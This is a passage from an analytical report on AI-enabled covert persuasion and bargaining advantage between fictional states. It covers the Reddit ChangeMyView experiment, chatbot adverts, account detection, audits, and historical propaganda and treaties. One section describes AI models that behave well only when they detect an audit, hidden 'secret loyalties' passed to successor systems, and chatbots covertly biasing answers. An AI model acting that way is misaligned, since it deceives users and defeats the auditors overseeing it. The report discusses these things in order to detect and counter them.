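The best-documented case of covert AI persuasion is the University of Zurich's experiment on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used 34 accounts to post AI-written arguments without disclosing the use of AI. Some of the accounts claimed false identities. The researchers also used AI models to guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts and tailor replies to them. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them.

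The ChangeMyView experiment came to light because the researchers told the moderators about it on 17 March, after they had finished. The moderators told users on 26 April. The forum has detailed rules and careful moderators, so keeping such an experiment secret there for four months should have been fairly difficult.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about larger campaigns. Members of the research team reviewed the comments before they appeared (Willison 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*), so they could have removed anything that looked suspicious. The experiment also used thirty-four accounts, which are easier to hide than thousands. Some forum members doubted whether the researchers could be sure that the users they were persuading were human.

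The forum's members objected that the researchers had experimented on them without their consent, profiled them, and lied to them about traumatic experiences. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university gave the lead researcher a warning but stood by its approval of the study. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments but argued, in an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, that the subject was important enough to justify it. By then the parties knew what had happened and who had done it, but they still disagreed about how wrong it was.

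Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis suggests that a systematic search might have found the accounts sooner. Nearly all the AI comments appealed to some authority, such as a published source or the writer's supposed experience. Earlier studies had found no such appeal in most human arguments on the forum. But Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the AI comments with human replies in the same discussions, and they used another AI model to classify the AI comments. A different campaign might also leave different signs, or none that anyone has thought to look for.

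### Adverts in a chatbot's answers

Users can also fail to notice influence in conversations they start. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip or writing a story. For about two-thirds of them, the chatbot worked adverts for real products into its answers, nearly eight times per conversation on average.

Between 67% and 88% of these people noticed products or brands, depending on which version of the chatbot they used. Fewer recognised them as advertising. Some assumed the chatbot had mentioned a company because the company was popular or trustworthy, and others mistook links to advertisers for references. About half of the people whose chatbot carried a "sponsored" label said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly any clicked on it.

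People rated the GPT-4o version with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than the version with no adverts. They became much more critical once the researchers explained what the chatbot had been doing, and some felt tricked. Similarly, an audience that seems content with an actor like Norland may stay that way only until it learns what the actor is doing.

The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and people may have become more alert to advertising in chatbots since then. But Tang and colleagues' chatbot advertised at every remotely relevant opportunity, and they expected adverts to be even harder to recognise in a commercial chatbot that included fewer of them. A political bias could be harder still to notice, because a description of Velia that is slightly less friendly than it should be contains nothing as obvious as a brand name. The people who barely noticed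 false claims in the persuasion experiments had much clearer evidence than this.

Comments on a public forum remain available to study later, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot's answers in a private conversation. Norland's users might each receive a slightly biased answer about Velia without anyone outside the company being able to compare the answers.

### Finding covert accounts

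Campaigners sometimes fail to hide their work. OpenAI exposed five covert operations in 2024, and it could see what its customers had asked ChatGPT to write. Outsiders can sometimes expose a campaign too. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found the fake accounts promoting Nvidia's chip sales, presumably without that kind of access.

The operations that OpenAI exposed had not spread far, but the company may have caught only the clumsy ones. Exposed campaigns can't show how often such campaigns succeed, because nobody knows how many were never exposed.

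It is tempting to think that better software for detecting AI accounts would solve the problem. Suppose, as an illustration, that a platform has a million accounts and 1,000 of them are covert. It has a test that catches 95% of the covert accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert accounts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary accounts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
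| All accounts | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The test flags 10,940 accounts, but only 950 of them are covert, so a flag is right about 9% of the time. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here s is the share of covert accounts that the test catches, f is the share of ordinary accounts that it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all accounts that are covert. If only 100 accounts were covert, fewer than 1% of flagged accounts would be covert.

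If the platform banned every flagged account, it would silence more than ten ordinary users for each covert account it removed. It could instead apply a second test to the flagged accounts. If this test were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 90% of the accounts that failed both would be covert. In practice, an ordinary user who writes like a machine might fail both tests for the same reason. Evidence unrelated to writing style, such as many accounts sharing a device or payment method, would be more useful.

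Investigators can discover a campaign without finding every account. Suppose each covert account has a 0.5% chance of being detected. The chance that at least one of n accounts is detected is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 16% for 34 accounts, the number in the Reddit experiment, and over 99% for 1,000. This calculation treats the detections as independent, but accounts that use the same software may all escape notice or all be exposed by the same flaw. Even so, a campaign large enough to move a whole country's opinion would probably be easier to discover than one aimed at a few dozen officials.

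Discovering a covert account doesn't reveal who paid for it. Norland's government could have hired a contractor, or a company in Norland might be campaigning against Velia for its own reasons. Velia might be confident that Norland's government was responsible but unable to convince its neighbours.

### The traces that bargains leave

Norland would find it hard to hide its agreement with Velia. Velia has to withdraw from the defence pact publicly, and thousands of people in its hospitals and tax offices will use the new systems. The people who drafted the terms, the lawyers who checked them and the ministers who signed them also know what was agreed. If AI agents handled some of the negotiations, there may be a transcript of every offer. Investigators could use it to check whether Norland's agent had invented a competing bid, which would be much harder to prove if someone had made the claim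 in an unrecorded conversation.

These records are useful only to someone who can obtain them. Norland might keep the transcripts to itself, and its contract with Velia might forbid either side to publish the price. The two governments could also leave the most important condition out of the contract, and Velia might then stop contesting the sea border a few months after signing.

Even a full record wouldn't show how much Norland gained from having better AI. In the earlier bargaining example, Norland got 101 with a better agent and would have got 95 with an equal one, but an auditor would see only the 101. Velia's negotiators may not realize they did badly either, just as people with weaker agents in Anthropic's Project Deal apparently didn't notice. Anthropic could measure the difference because it ran the same market several times with different agents, but governments negotiate a treaty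 only once.

The effect of a persuasion campaign is even harder to isolate. A campaign that reached 5% of a neighbouring public once would shift average opinion by about 0.65 points, according to the earlier calculation. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people before the campaign and another 1,000 afterwards, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Chance alone could easily produce a two-point difference between the surveys. The researchers would need about 23,000 people in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.65 points. They would still have to separate the effect of Norland's AI from that of Velia's real default on the port contract.

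A government could still respond to harmful influence without proving how much AI contributed. It could act against false identities because they deceive people, or reject a contract because it creates too much dependence.

### Making influence visible

A company that runs a chatbot could publish the instructions it gives the model. This has already helped researchers, who traced Grok's bias on abortion to a single guideline that X had made public. Norland would take a greater risk by secretly instructing a chatbot to criticise Velia if it had to publish all the chatbot's instructions and employees could expose any that it left out. But the Grok guideline didn't mention abortion, so people also need to test what a model does with its instructions. A company could also produce a bias through training, without writing any instruction.

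Telling users directly may achieve less. In Tang and colleagues' study, about half of the people whose chatbot labelled its adverts missed the label. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that requiring AI accounts to identify themselves won't be enough. They want independent auditors to examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible.

An auditor could ask a chatbot 4,000 questions, which nobody could do with a human lobbyist. The questions would come in 2,000 pairs, identical except that one described Velia and the other described an imaginary country with the same record. If the auditor scored how favourable each answer was from 0 to 100, and the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average difference would be accurate to within about 0.4 points. That is precise enough to detect a bias of one or two points.

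The test would miss a model that behaved well whenever it detected an audit, or that gave biased advice only to Velia's ministers. Forethought calls a more advanced version of this problem a secret loyalty, in which an AI would appear to serve the law and the public while pursuing the interests of a small group. A company's chief executive could have AI workers build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would then build it into their successors without any human employee knowing.

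Researchers have already built AI systems that hide a goal until they have an opportunity to act on it. The wider danger that Forethought describes would need AI far more capable than the models available when it wrote in 2025. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model itself, its training data and its training code, as well as testing its answers. Detection could still be very difficult if the developer's technology were well ahead of the auditors', which is also when checks would be most needed. Governments could reduce the danger by buying AI for important work from several independent suppliers, as Forethought also suggests, and comparing the advice they receive.

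Usage records could reveal campaigns that no test of the model would find. A model may have no bias against Velia and still write 50,000 hostile comments for a customer who asks for them. Its developer can see those requests, but may not want to expose a valuable customer or its own government. Independent investigators could search the records for coordinated activity, under rules that keep them from reading ordinary people's conversations. Forethought also proposes that developers share information about how they use their computing power, which might expose a large undisclosed project. Neither measure would help much if Norland ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers, because the model's developer would have no records of Norland's use.

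Governments could make bargains easier to judge by publishing their terms. Article 102 of the UN Charter already requires member states to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them. That requirement doesn't cover a contract between Velia's health ministry and a private company in Norland. A public register of such contracts could show the length of each one, any limits on changing supplier, and what happens to the service during a political dispute. It wouldn't reveal unwritten promises, but it would let people judge the combined effect of contracts that seem harmless separately. If 12 of Velia's ministries each bought a different system from Norland, each purchase might seem sensible to the officials in that ministry, but someone reading the register could see that Norland was able to stop the work of all 12.

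## Historical cases of swaying a public

Governments and broadcasters had large advantages over their rivals in communication long before AI. Historians have read the secret files on some of these cases, and economists have measured how many votes changed in others. Four are especially relevant to Norland's campaign: Britain's propaganda in the United States during the First World War, American intervention in Italy's 1948 election, the spread of Fox News, and Silvio Berlusconi's television channels. They differ in the type of advantage, its effects, the evidence for those effects, whether people noticed at the time, and how rivals responded.

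### Britain in the United States, 1914 to 1917

Like Norland, Britain tried to turn a neutral public against a rival. On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war, a British ship cut Germany's transatlantic telegraph cables. Germany could still use radio or other countries' cables, but British censors now controlled much of the war news that reached American newspapers.

Germany started the contest for American opinion, according to M. L. Sanders's *Wellington House and British Propaganda during the First World War*. Its posters, leaflets and pamphlets alarmed the British cabinet, which set up a secret bureau at Wellington House in London to reply. Matzke (2017), in *Imperialists Like Us*, describes how the bureau recruited popular authors, disguised the origin of their pamphlets and mailed them to American politicians, church leaders, academics and journalists. Sir Gilbert Parker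 ran the American department, and his mailing list grew from 13,000 names in 1915 to 160,000 in 1917, according to 1914-1918-online's *War Propaganda Bureau*. He also supplied material to 512 newspapers. The 1917 list covered only about 0.16% of Americans, but many of the people on it wrote or spoke to the public for a living.

British propaganda mixed truth with falsehood. A famous report on German atrocities in Belgium described both real and alleged crimes. British agents also publicised German sabotage in the United States while hiding Britain's part in uncovering it, as the historian Luff writes in a passage quoted by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. The sabotage was real, but Americans did not know that the information came from Britain.

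Germany also had speakers, pamphlets and friendly newspapers, but it was worse than Britain at keeping secrets. In August 1915, the New York World published papers from a German official's briefcase that revealed plans to influence the American press. Sanders, quoted by HistoryNet, judged British propaganda far more effective than Germany's "crude, clumsy" early efforts.

The United States eventually joined the war on Britain's side, but German submarines had a great deal to do with it:

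| Date | Event | American response |
|---|---|---|
| May 1915 | A submarine sinks the liner Lusitania, killing 128 Americans | Protests, but no war |
| November 1916 | Woodrow Wilson's supporters campaign on his having kept the country out of the war | Voters re-elect him |
| 1 February 1917 | Germany begins attacking neutral ships without restriction | Wilson breaks off diplomatic relations two days later |
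| 1 March 1917 | Newspapers publish the Zimmermann telegram | Widespread anger |
| Mid-March 1917 | Submarines sink several American ships | Wilson's cabinet supports war |
| 6 April 1917 | Congress declares war | |

Wellington House had been at work for more than two years when Wilson won re-election. The United States then went to war about nine weeks after Germany changed its submarine policy, and Wilson gave that change as his main reason when he addressed Congress. The timing suggests that the submarines were the immediate cause.

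Propaganda may still have affected how Americans judged the two sides. Britain's naval blockade also violated the rights of neutral traders, and people who already sympathised with Britain may have found it easier to forgive. But Americans would probably have resented Germany's submarines more even without Parker's pamphlets, because the submarines killed Americans while the blockade cost them money. Americans' growing trade with Britain and France also gave them a stake in the war's outcome.

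The Zimmermann telegram shows the value of the cables more clearly. In January 1917, the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war, and offered to help Mexico recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Germany had no cables of its own, so it sent the message over an American diplomatic line that passed through Britain, where codebreakers read it. Before giving the text to Washington, British officials obtained a second copy in Mexico, which helped them hide how they had got the first. Many Americans suspected a forgery until Zimmermann admitted that he had sent the telegram.

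Control of communications helped Britain here by giving it an important, true story to tell. AI might give Norland a similar advantage if it found damaging facts in Velia's records that Velia's own officials had overlooked. Norland could hardly expect the same effect from skilful writing alone.

Exposure came too late to help Germany. Parker described some of his work in an American magazine in 1918, but HistoryNet says the British public didn't learn of the operation until 1935. By then, many Americans blamed propaganda, along with bankers and arms manufacturers, for drawing them into the war, and Congress passed a series of neutrality laws. When Britain needed American help again in 1939, its officials at first avoided open propaganda in the United States for fear of reviving these suspicions. Some Americans also dismissed early reports of Nazi atrocities as another British invention. Norland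 would face similar distrust if it deceived Velia's neighbours and later needed them to believe something true.

### The Italian election of 1948

In 1948, the United States had an even greater advantage over its rival. Italy was poor after the war and relied on American food and fuel. In the Italian election on 18 April, a pro-Western government led by the Christian Democrats faced the Popular Front, an alliance of Communists and Socialists.

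American officials and their allies used both open and secret methods. A 2018 London School of Economics article describes letters from Italian-Americans, "friendship trains" full of gifts, help from Frank Sinatra and Gary Cooper, and suitcases of money handed over in Rome's hotels. The Wilson Center's *By All Feasible Means* recounts that American officials also publicly linked economic aid to the Front's defeat. In March, Secretary of State George Marshall warned that aid would end if the Communists won. The United States, Britain and France then announced that they favoured returning the disputed city of Trieste to Italy.

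The warning about aid makes this a doubtful example of prevailing without coercion. American supplies were already arriving and Italians could reasonably expect them to continue, so warning that they would stop if people voted the wrong way was a threat by Nozick's standard. The Marshall Plan had barely begun, so its aid was closer to an offer. The letters and radio broadcasts were partly persuasion, but they carried the same warning. Even if American intervention decided the election, it would not show how much persuasion alone could have achieved.

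The Christian Democrats won 48.5% of the vote, up from 35.2% in 1946. The Popular Front won 31%, although its two parties had won almost 40% when they ran separately in 1946. Many commentators and historians have credited the United States with this result, as did the Truman administration, according to LSE. Miller (1983), in *Taking Off the Gloves*, calls the intervention a watershed in American foreign policy because officials drew lasting conclusions from it about how to fight communism.

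Mistry (2006), in *The case for political warfare*, is more sceptical that this was an American triumph. He describes how James Dunn, the US ambassador in Rome, helped encourage a "perception of victory" around an improvised campaign, and argues that the strategy that grew out of it overlooked the crucial part Italians had played. The Catholic Church organised voters throughout the country, and the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February had frightened many people who had received no letters from America.

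The election results also cast some doubt on whether the campaign converted left-wing voters. The Socialists had split in 1947, and a list of moderate Socialists outside the Front won 7.1%. Together with the Front's 31%, that gave the left 38%, only slightly below its total in 1946. Most of the Christian Democrats' gain seems to have come from smaller parties of the centre and right. Voters could have moved in several directions at once, so many may still have been converted. But the Americans may have done more to unite opponents of communism than to win over its supporters.

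The open campaign was obvious to Italians. The secret funding stayed largely hidden until American congressional investigations in the 1970s, although the Front had accused its opponents of serving Washington all along. The Front could answer American arguments more easily than it could match American wealth. It had Soviet support, but Moscow couldn't send as much food as the United States did, and it backed Yugoslavia's claim to Trieste.

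### Measuring the effect of Fox News

The American campaign reached all of Italy at about the same time, so historians have no comparable Italian electorate without it. Television sometimes provides such a comparison because it spreads unevenly. If a channel reaches one town before an election and a similar town only afterwards, researchers can compare how the two towns' votes changed:

effect = change in towns with the channel − change in towns without it

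If a party gains 4 points in towns with the channel and 3.5 in towns without it, the channel's estimated effect is 0.5 points. This is correct only if the party would have gained the same amount in both groups without the channel. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the towns were similar and had voted alike in earlier years.

DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used this method in *The Fox News Effect* to study Fox News, the conservative channel that Rupert Murdoch launched in October 1996. Local cable companies decided whether to carry the channel, and neighbouring towns often got it in different years. By November 2000, it was available in about a fifth of the 9,256 towns in their sample, which covered 28 states.

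A simple comparison suggests that Fox News hurt the Republicans. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, their share rose by 5.9 points in towns with the channel and 7.1 points in towns without it. But Fox News had reached larger and more urban towns first, and these differed from the rest in ways that also affected voting. When DellaVigna and Kaplan gave towns with more voters more weight and took other differences into account, the estimate changed considerably:

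| Differences taken into account | Estimated effect on the Republican share (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.25 |
| Population, such as education and income | 0.27 |
| Population and size of the cable system | 0.80 |
| These and the congressional district | 0.42 |
| These and the county, instead of the district | 0.69 |

The first two estimates could easily be due to chance. DellaVigna and Kaplan relied on the last two, which compare nearby towns with similar people and cable systems. Among towns in the same area, earlier voting didn't predict which ones would get Fox News.

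They also checked for effects where there should have been none. Towns that got the channel only after the 2000 election showed no unusual change before it arrived. Towns that had it by 2000 also showed no clear difference from 1988 to 1992 or from 1992 to 1996, before the channel existed. These last two tests provide limited evidence because they covered fewer than half of the towns and were too imprecise to exclude an effect of half a point.

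An earlier draft of the paper had found no effect. It gave small towns the same weight as large ones, left out four states, and included over 500 towns whose cable or voting data were probably unreliable. DellaVigna and Kaplan had good reasons for changing each of these choices, but the result depended on how they analysed the data.

Fox News affected few votes overall because most people didn't watch it. Access through cable led an estimated additional 3.7% of a town's residents to watch for at least half an hour a week. If that moved the town's vote by 0.42 points, roughly one in nine of these extra viewers changed their vote. A fuller calculation that accounts for non-voters gives 11.6%. Estimates of the share of viewers persuaded, among those who weren't already Republican, range from 3% to 28% depending on the definition of a viewer and the comparison used. Part of the effect probably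 came from conservatives in Democratic districts who would not otherwise have voted.

DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News shifted about 200,000 votes nationwide in the 2000 presidential election, or 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points. That implied a shift of about 10,800 votes in Florida, where George W. Bush's official margin was 537. This small effect was therefore probably enough to decide the election, though many other small factors would have been enough too.

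Later research suggests that the effect grew. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used Fox News's channel number, which affected how much people watched it but had little to do with their politics. Viewers who watched 2.5 more minutes a week because of a favourable number became 0.3 percentage points more likely to vote Republican. The researchers then modelled how voters choose channels and how their views change. According to The Emory Wheel, the student newspaper at Martin's university, they estimated from this model that Fox News added 0.46 points to the Republican vote in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008.

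The last two figures are much less certain than the effect of the extra minutes, because they depend on imagining an America without Fox News. In an interview quoted by the Benton Institute, Yurukoglu said there was "a non-trivial amount of uncertainty" and that the effect was higher than he would have guessed. *From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) studied elections up to 2020 and also found that the channel had moved Americans' views and party loyalties to the right.

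People knew Fox News's politics, and its competitors were free to respond. CNN was already available in every town DellaVigna and Kaplan studied, and MSNBC later attracted a liberal audience. The effect was smaller where viewers had more choice, falling by 0.13 to 0.19 points for every ten additional cable channels. Those channels may have offered competing views, or they may have drawn viewers away from Fox News.

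### Berlusconi's television channels

Berlusconi's channels, later known as Mediaset, influenced voters before they broadcast any news. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared Italian towns that could receive the channels early in the 1980s with towns that got them later. At the time, the channels mainly showed soap operas, cartoons, films, sport and game shows. They introduced news only in 1991, when almost everyone could receive them.

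Italian law restricted private television to local stations, so Berlusconi bought many of them and had them broadcast the same programmes at the same time. By 1985, he had 1,710 transmitters and could reach about half the population. He entered politics only in late 1993, after corruption scandals had destroyed the old governing parties, so he can't have placed the transmitters to win votes for his party, which didn't yet exist.

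The transmitters tended to serve richer areas, however, and such areas might have voted for him anyway. The researchers dealt with this by using hills. Two neighbouring towns can be equally far from a transmitter, with a ridge blocking the signal to only one of them. In simplified form, they estimated:

vote share = β × actual signal + γ × signal if the land were flat + other factors

The second term accounts for the location and power of the transmitters. What remains in β comes mostly from the accidental effects of the landscape. In the 2017 draft of the study, a stronger signal in 1985 (by one standard deviation) raised the vote for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, by these amounts:

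| Election | Effect on Forza Italia's share (points) |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.85 |
| 1996 | 0.71 |
| 2001 | 0.83 |
| 2006 | 0.95 |
| 2008 | 1.02 |
| 2013 | 0.20 |

The 2013 figure could be due to chance. The signal had no clear relationship with how towns voted between 1976 and 1992, which supports the method. Even after the researchers accounted for the landscape, the signal was somewhat stronger in towns with higher incomes and more education. They controlled for income and education, but couldn't rule out every other difference between towns.

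These figures measure the effect of a town getting the channels about three years earlier than others. If each year of access had the same effect, which Durante and colleagues admit is a strong assumption, entertainment television in the 1980s added about 1.5 points to Forza Italia's national share in 1994. They estimated that without towns' early access to the channels, Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer constituency seats in 1994 and 61 fewer in 1996.

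Among people who had first received the channels before age 10 or after age 55, the effect was close to 10 points. Older viewers became attached to the channels and later watched their pro-Berlusconi news. People who had watched as children did worse on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and took less interest in politics. In 2013, when the effect on Forza Italia disappeared, the same towns gave 0.5 points more to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by a former comedian. The channels may therefore have made people more receptive to a simple, populist style rather than to Berlusconi's policies.

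Berlusconi's opponents saw early that owning so much television gave him a dangerous advantage, even if nobody expected game shows to influence votes. They sensibly tried to limit that advantage but lacked the power to do so. Italy's Constitutional Court ruled against arrangements like his in 1981, and prosecutors tried to disconnect his transmitters in 1984, but Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, his political ally, issued a decree that kept them running. The left's calls for media reform later helped push Berlusconi into politics, because he feared what a left-wing government would do to his business.

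### What the cases imply for an AI campaign

The two measured effects are mostly about one percentage point or less, except in the later and less certain estimates for Fox News. Effects of that size can decide a close election without turning a whole public against anyone. Both also came from sustained exposure, since Fox News had four years to reach viewers before the 2000 election and the Italian channels had about a decade before Berlusconi ran for office. In experiments, by contrast, AI changes opinions within minutes, but most of the effect then fades.

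American opinion moved fastest in early 1917, when the public learned of real German actions. A campaign can prepare people to interpret such actions in its favour, but it can't count on a rival to take them.

In all four cases, the advantage came from resources or access to an audience rather than greater skill at argument. Britain had the cables, the United States had aid to give or withhold, and Murdoch and Berlusconi had access to millions of homes. For Norland, the nearest equivalent would be a chatbot that people use every day, rather than a slightly more eloquent model.

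Discovering the influence gave people only limited protection from it. Fox News broadcast its opinions openly, and DellaVigna and Kaplan found no sign that its effect had worn off by 2004. Secrecy helped Wellington House because Americans would have discounted pamphlets they knew came from a government at war, but open influence can last if the audience enjoys it. Besides proof of what Norland was doing, Velia's ministers would therefore need either other sources that people wanted to use or the power to change who controlled the existing ones.

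### The campaigns that history remembers

These cases can't show how often such campaigns work, because people remember famous successes and forget most failures. Suppose governments run 100 covert campaigns and 10 succeed. If historians learn of eight successes and nine failures, the success rate will look like nearly 50% instead of 10%. Secrecy could also make the rate look too low. If successes are better hidden, and historians learn of only one success and 30 failures, the rate will look like about 3%.

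The people best placed to describe a propaganda campaign often have reasons to exaggerate its effect. Adam Matthew Digital's *The British Propaganda Effort 1914-1919* notes that British propagandists were making very large claims for their work before the war ended. Their opponents had reasons to agree, since German nationalists could blame defeat on enemy lies, and Americans who regretted the war could say Britain had tricked them. According to 1914-1918-online's *Propaganda Media in War Politics*, governments on each side also tended to believe their rivals had better propaganda.

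Measurement reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Economists studied Fox News and Mediaset because both became important. The publishers Rusconi and Mondadori also launched national television networks in Italy, then sold them to Berlusconi, and few people would think to study the networks' influence on voters under their original owners. A study that finds no effect may also remain little known, as DellaVigna and Kaplan's first draft could have.

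Citing only successes such as Wellington House and the 1948 Italian election can exaggerate what propaganda can do. Looking at the losing side in the same contests partly corrects for this. Germany began its American campaign before Britain did and also paid for pamphlets, speakers and newspapers, but it failed to keep the United States neutral and ended up at war with it. In Italy, the Soviet Union supported the side that lost the election.

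## Historical cases of winning concessions

Norland's deal with Velia resembles the treaties and loans through which richer countries have gained trading rights, military bases and control over other governments' finances. Four well-documented cases involve Britain. It opened Chinese ports to its merchants in 1842 and the French market to its manufactured goods in 1860. European bankers, many of them in London, lent heavily to Egypt before the British army occupied the country in 1882. In 1940, Britain was the weaker side and gave the United States base rights in return for old warships. The stronger side had a clear lead in each case, but the consequences the weaker side could expect for refusing ranged from no change to bombardment.

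### Britain's industrial lead

By the mid-nineteenth century, Britain had the world's most developed economy, as Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues note in *Britain in an international context* (2015). In 1870, only Australia produced more per head, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016). But Britain was a small country, so its share of world output was never very large. The economist Angus Maddison put it at about 3% in 1700, 5% in 1820, 9% in 1870 and 8% in 1913.

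Britain's lead in industry was much larger, but it did not last long. A Rogers State University lecture slide, *World Capitalism*, puts Britain's share of world industrial production at 32% in 1870, 14% just before the First World War and 9% by 1930. British factory output rose between 1870 and 1913, but American and German output grew much faster.

All these figures are rough. Maddison warned in *The World Economy* (2003) that he had weaker evidence for Africa than for other regions, and that the best evidence for the centuries before 1820 concerned population, not output. Devec's *Maddison Project* points out that the database that continues his work gives no margins of error. Researchers also have to convert every country's output into common prices. Jutta Bolt, who works on the database, found that simply switching from 1990 prices to 2011 prices didn't improve the estimates for the years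 before 1940.

Even comparisons between well-studied countries are uncertain. *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates*, from Capital as Power, describes conflicting estimates of output per head in Britain and the United States. In one, the two countries were level until about 1870. In another, Britain was catching up with the United States until 1870 and then fell behind.

If Maddison's total for the world in 1870 were 20% too low, Britain's share would be 7.2% instead of 9%. Errors of that size wouldn't erase the large rise in Britain's share between 1700 and 1870, but they could easily account for the small fall by 1913. Davidson uses Britain's rise to estimate how far America's share could grow. But Britain never came close to producing half the world's output, so its history can't show what a country with that share could achieve.

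### Two treaties

Britain signed its treaties with China and France less than 18 years apart, on very different terms:

| | Nanjing, 1842 | France, 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| What Britain obtained | Five open ports, Hong Kong Island, 21 million silver dollars | An end to French bans on British manufactures, with duties of at most 30%, falling to 25% in 1864 |
| What the other side received | An end to the war | Lower British duties on wine and brandy, and none on silk and many other goods |
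| The alternative to signing | More fighting | Keeping the bans |
| Duration | Hong Kong "in perpetuity" | Ten years, then until either side gave a year's notice |

The French terms come from The Spectator's *The Commercial Treaty with France*. Each country also promised to give the other any lower duty it gave a third country on the same goods, and not to tax or ban coal exports.

Napoleon III, who had lived in exile in Britain, wanted freer trade, but in 1856 the French parliament rejected his government's plan to replace import bans with duties. *The French (Trade) Revolution of 1860* (Becuwe, Blancheton and Meissner, 2021) describes how his allies got round parliament by using the Emperor's power to change duties by treaty without its consent. In late 1859, the British MP Richard Cobden began secret talks in Paris. Only the Emperor and five others on the French side knew about them.

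The 1860 trade treaty with France cost Britain fairly little. William Gladstone, the chancellor, gave up a little over £1 million of revenue, when the government planned to spend about £70 million a year. He already wanted to reduce duties, and he extended the cuts to goods from every country. Iliasu (1971), in *The Cobden-Chevalier Commercial Treaty of 1860*, cites a memorandum in which Gladstone set out the commercial reasons for the treaty. France would gain from lower wine duties, and Britain hoped other countries would follow France towards free trade. Many did, and France signed 11 more treaties with European countries after 1860.

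The Emperor wanted the reform himself, so Britain was partly helping him overcome opponents at home. French manufacturers, who lost their protection, had no part in the talks. Velia's ministers might similarly welcome a deal with Norland that let them modernise hospitals over a medical union's objections, although the whole country would bear the consequences of leaving the defence pact.

### Did the treaty weaken France?

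The French politician Adolphe Thiers reportedly complained that the treaty had "wantonly ruined our manufactures". Becuwe and colleagues tested this by measuring how far France both exported and imported the same kinds of goods. For a single product, the index they used is:

index = 1 − |exports − imports| / (exports + imports)

If France exported 60 million francs' worth of woollen cloth and imported 20 million, the index would be 1 − 40/80 = 0.5. If it imported cloth but exported none, the index would be 0. For French trade as a whole, the index rose from between 0.12 and 0.14 in 1859–60 to 0.38 in 1872. If British competition had wiped out whole French industries, trade in their products would have gone in only one direction and the index would have stayed low. Among 178 detailed products, the index rose by about 0.09 more for those that France had previously banned.

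This is good evidence that French industry wasn't ruined, but weaker evidence that it did well. The index also rises when imports grow and exports stand still, and exports of the previously banned goods grew more slowly than other exports. Becuwe and colleagues had no comprehensive figures for French jobs or output. The government also lent companies 40 million francs to modernise, which must have helped some of them adjust.

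British exports to France more than doubled in the 1860s, and British imports of French wine doubled too, according to the Journal of Liberal History's *The Cobden-Chevalier Treaty is signed*. Trade was growing anyway, and economists disagree about how much of the increase the treaties caused. Still, both countries seem to have gained from the Cobden-Chevalier Treaty, much as Ricardo would have predicted.

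### What Britain took from China

China's concessions followed the Opium War, which began in 1839. Qing officials signed the treaty on 29 August 1842 aboard HMS Cornwallis, a British warship anchored in the Yangtze. The 21 million dollars that China agreed to pay covered 6 million for opium it had confiscated, 3 million for merchants' debts and 12 million for Britain's war costs, according to Chiculture, a Hong Kong website on Chinese history. Britain agreed to deduct any ransoms that its forces had collected from Chinese towns since August 1841, according to the treaty text in HK in Texts.

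The treaty also ended a system under which British merchants in Canton could deal only with licensed Chinese firms, according to an extract in The National Archives' *Hong Kong and the Opium Wars*. A supplementary treaty in 1843 promised Britain any privilege that China later gave another country. Britain made no such promise to China, though it made one to France in 1860. The USC US-China Institute's *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842* notes that the Nanjing treaty is usually considered the first of the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China.

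### When an economic lead was enough

An economic lead gives a country bargaining power only if the other side wants what it has. Britain had an industrial lead over both China and France, but it got what it wanted from China only by war. The East India Company had repeatedly asked for fixed tariffs and the right of its employees to live in China. The Chinese government had been able to refuse because it wanted little that Britain had to sell. In France, Britain could offer a large market for wine and silk to a ruler who already favoured a deal.

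Britain may also have bargained with France because France was too strong to coerce. The French had a powerful army and modern warships, and many people in Britain feared an invasion. China, by contrast, couldn't stop the British fleet from sailing up the Yangtze. In October 1860, nine months after the treaty with France, British and French troops captured Beijing together and won further concessions. Britain was still willing to use force against a weaker country, so we can't tell from the two treaties whether France's interest in trade or its army mattered more.

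Britain's better ships and guns let it defeat China in 1842 even though its economy was much smaller. Silicon Canals quotes Maddison's estimate that China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820, which would make its economy roughly six times as large as Britain's. A country could similarly gain a great deal from a technological lead long before its economy outgrew its rivals', although the lead that mattered in 1842 was military.

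### Destroyers for bases

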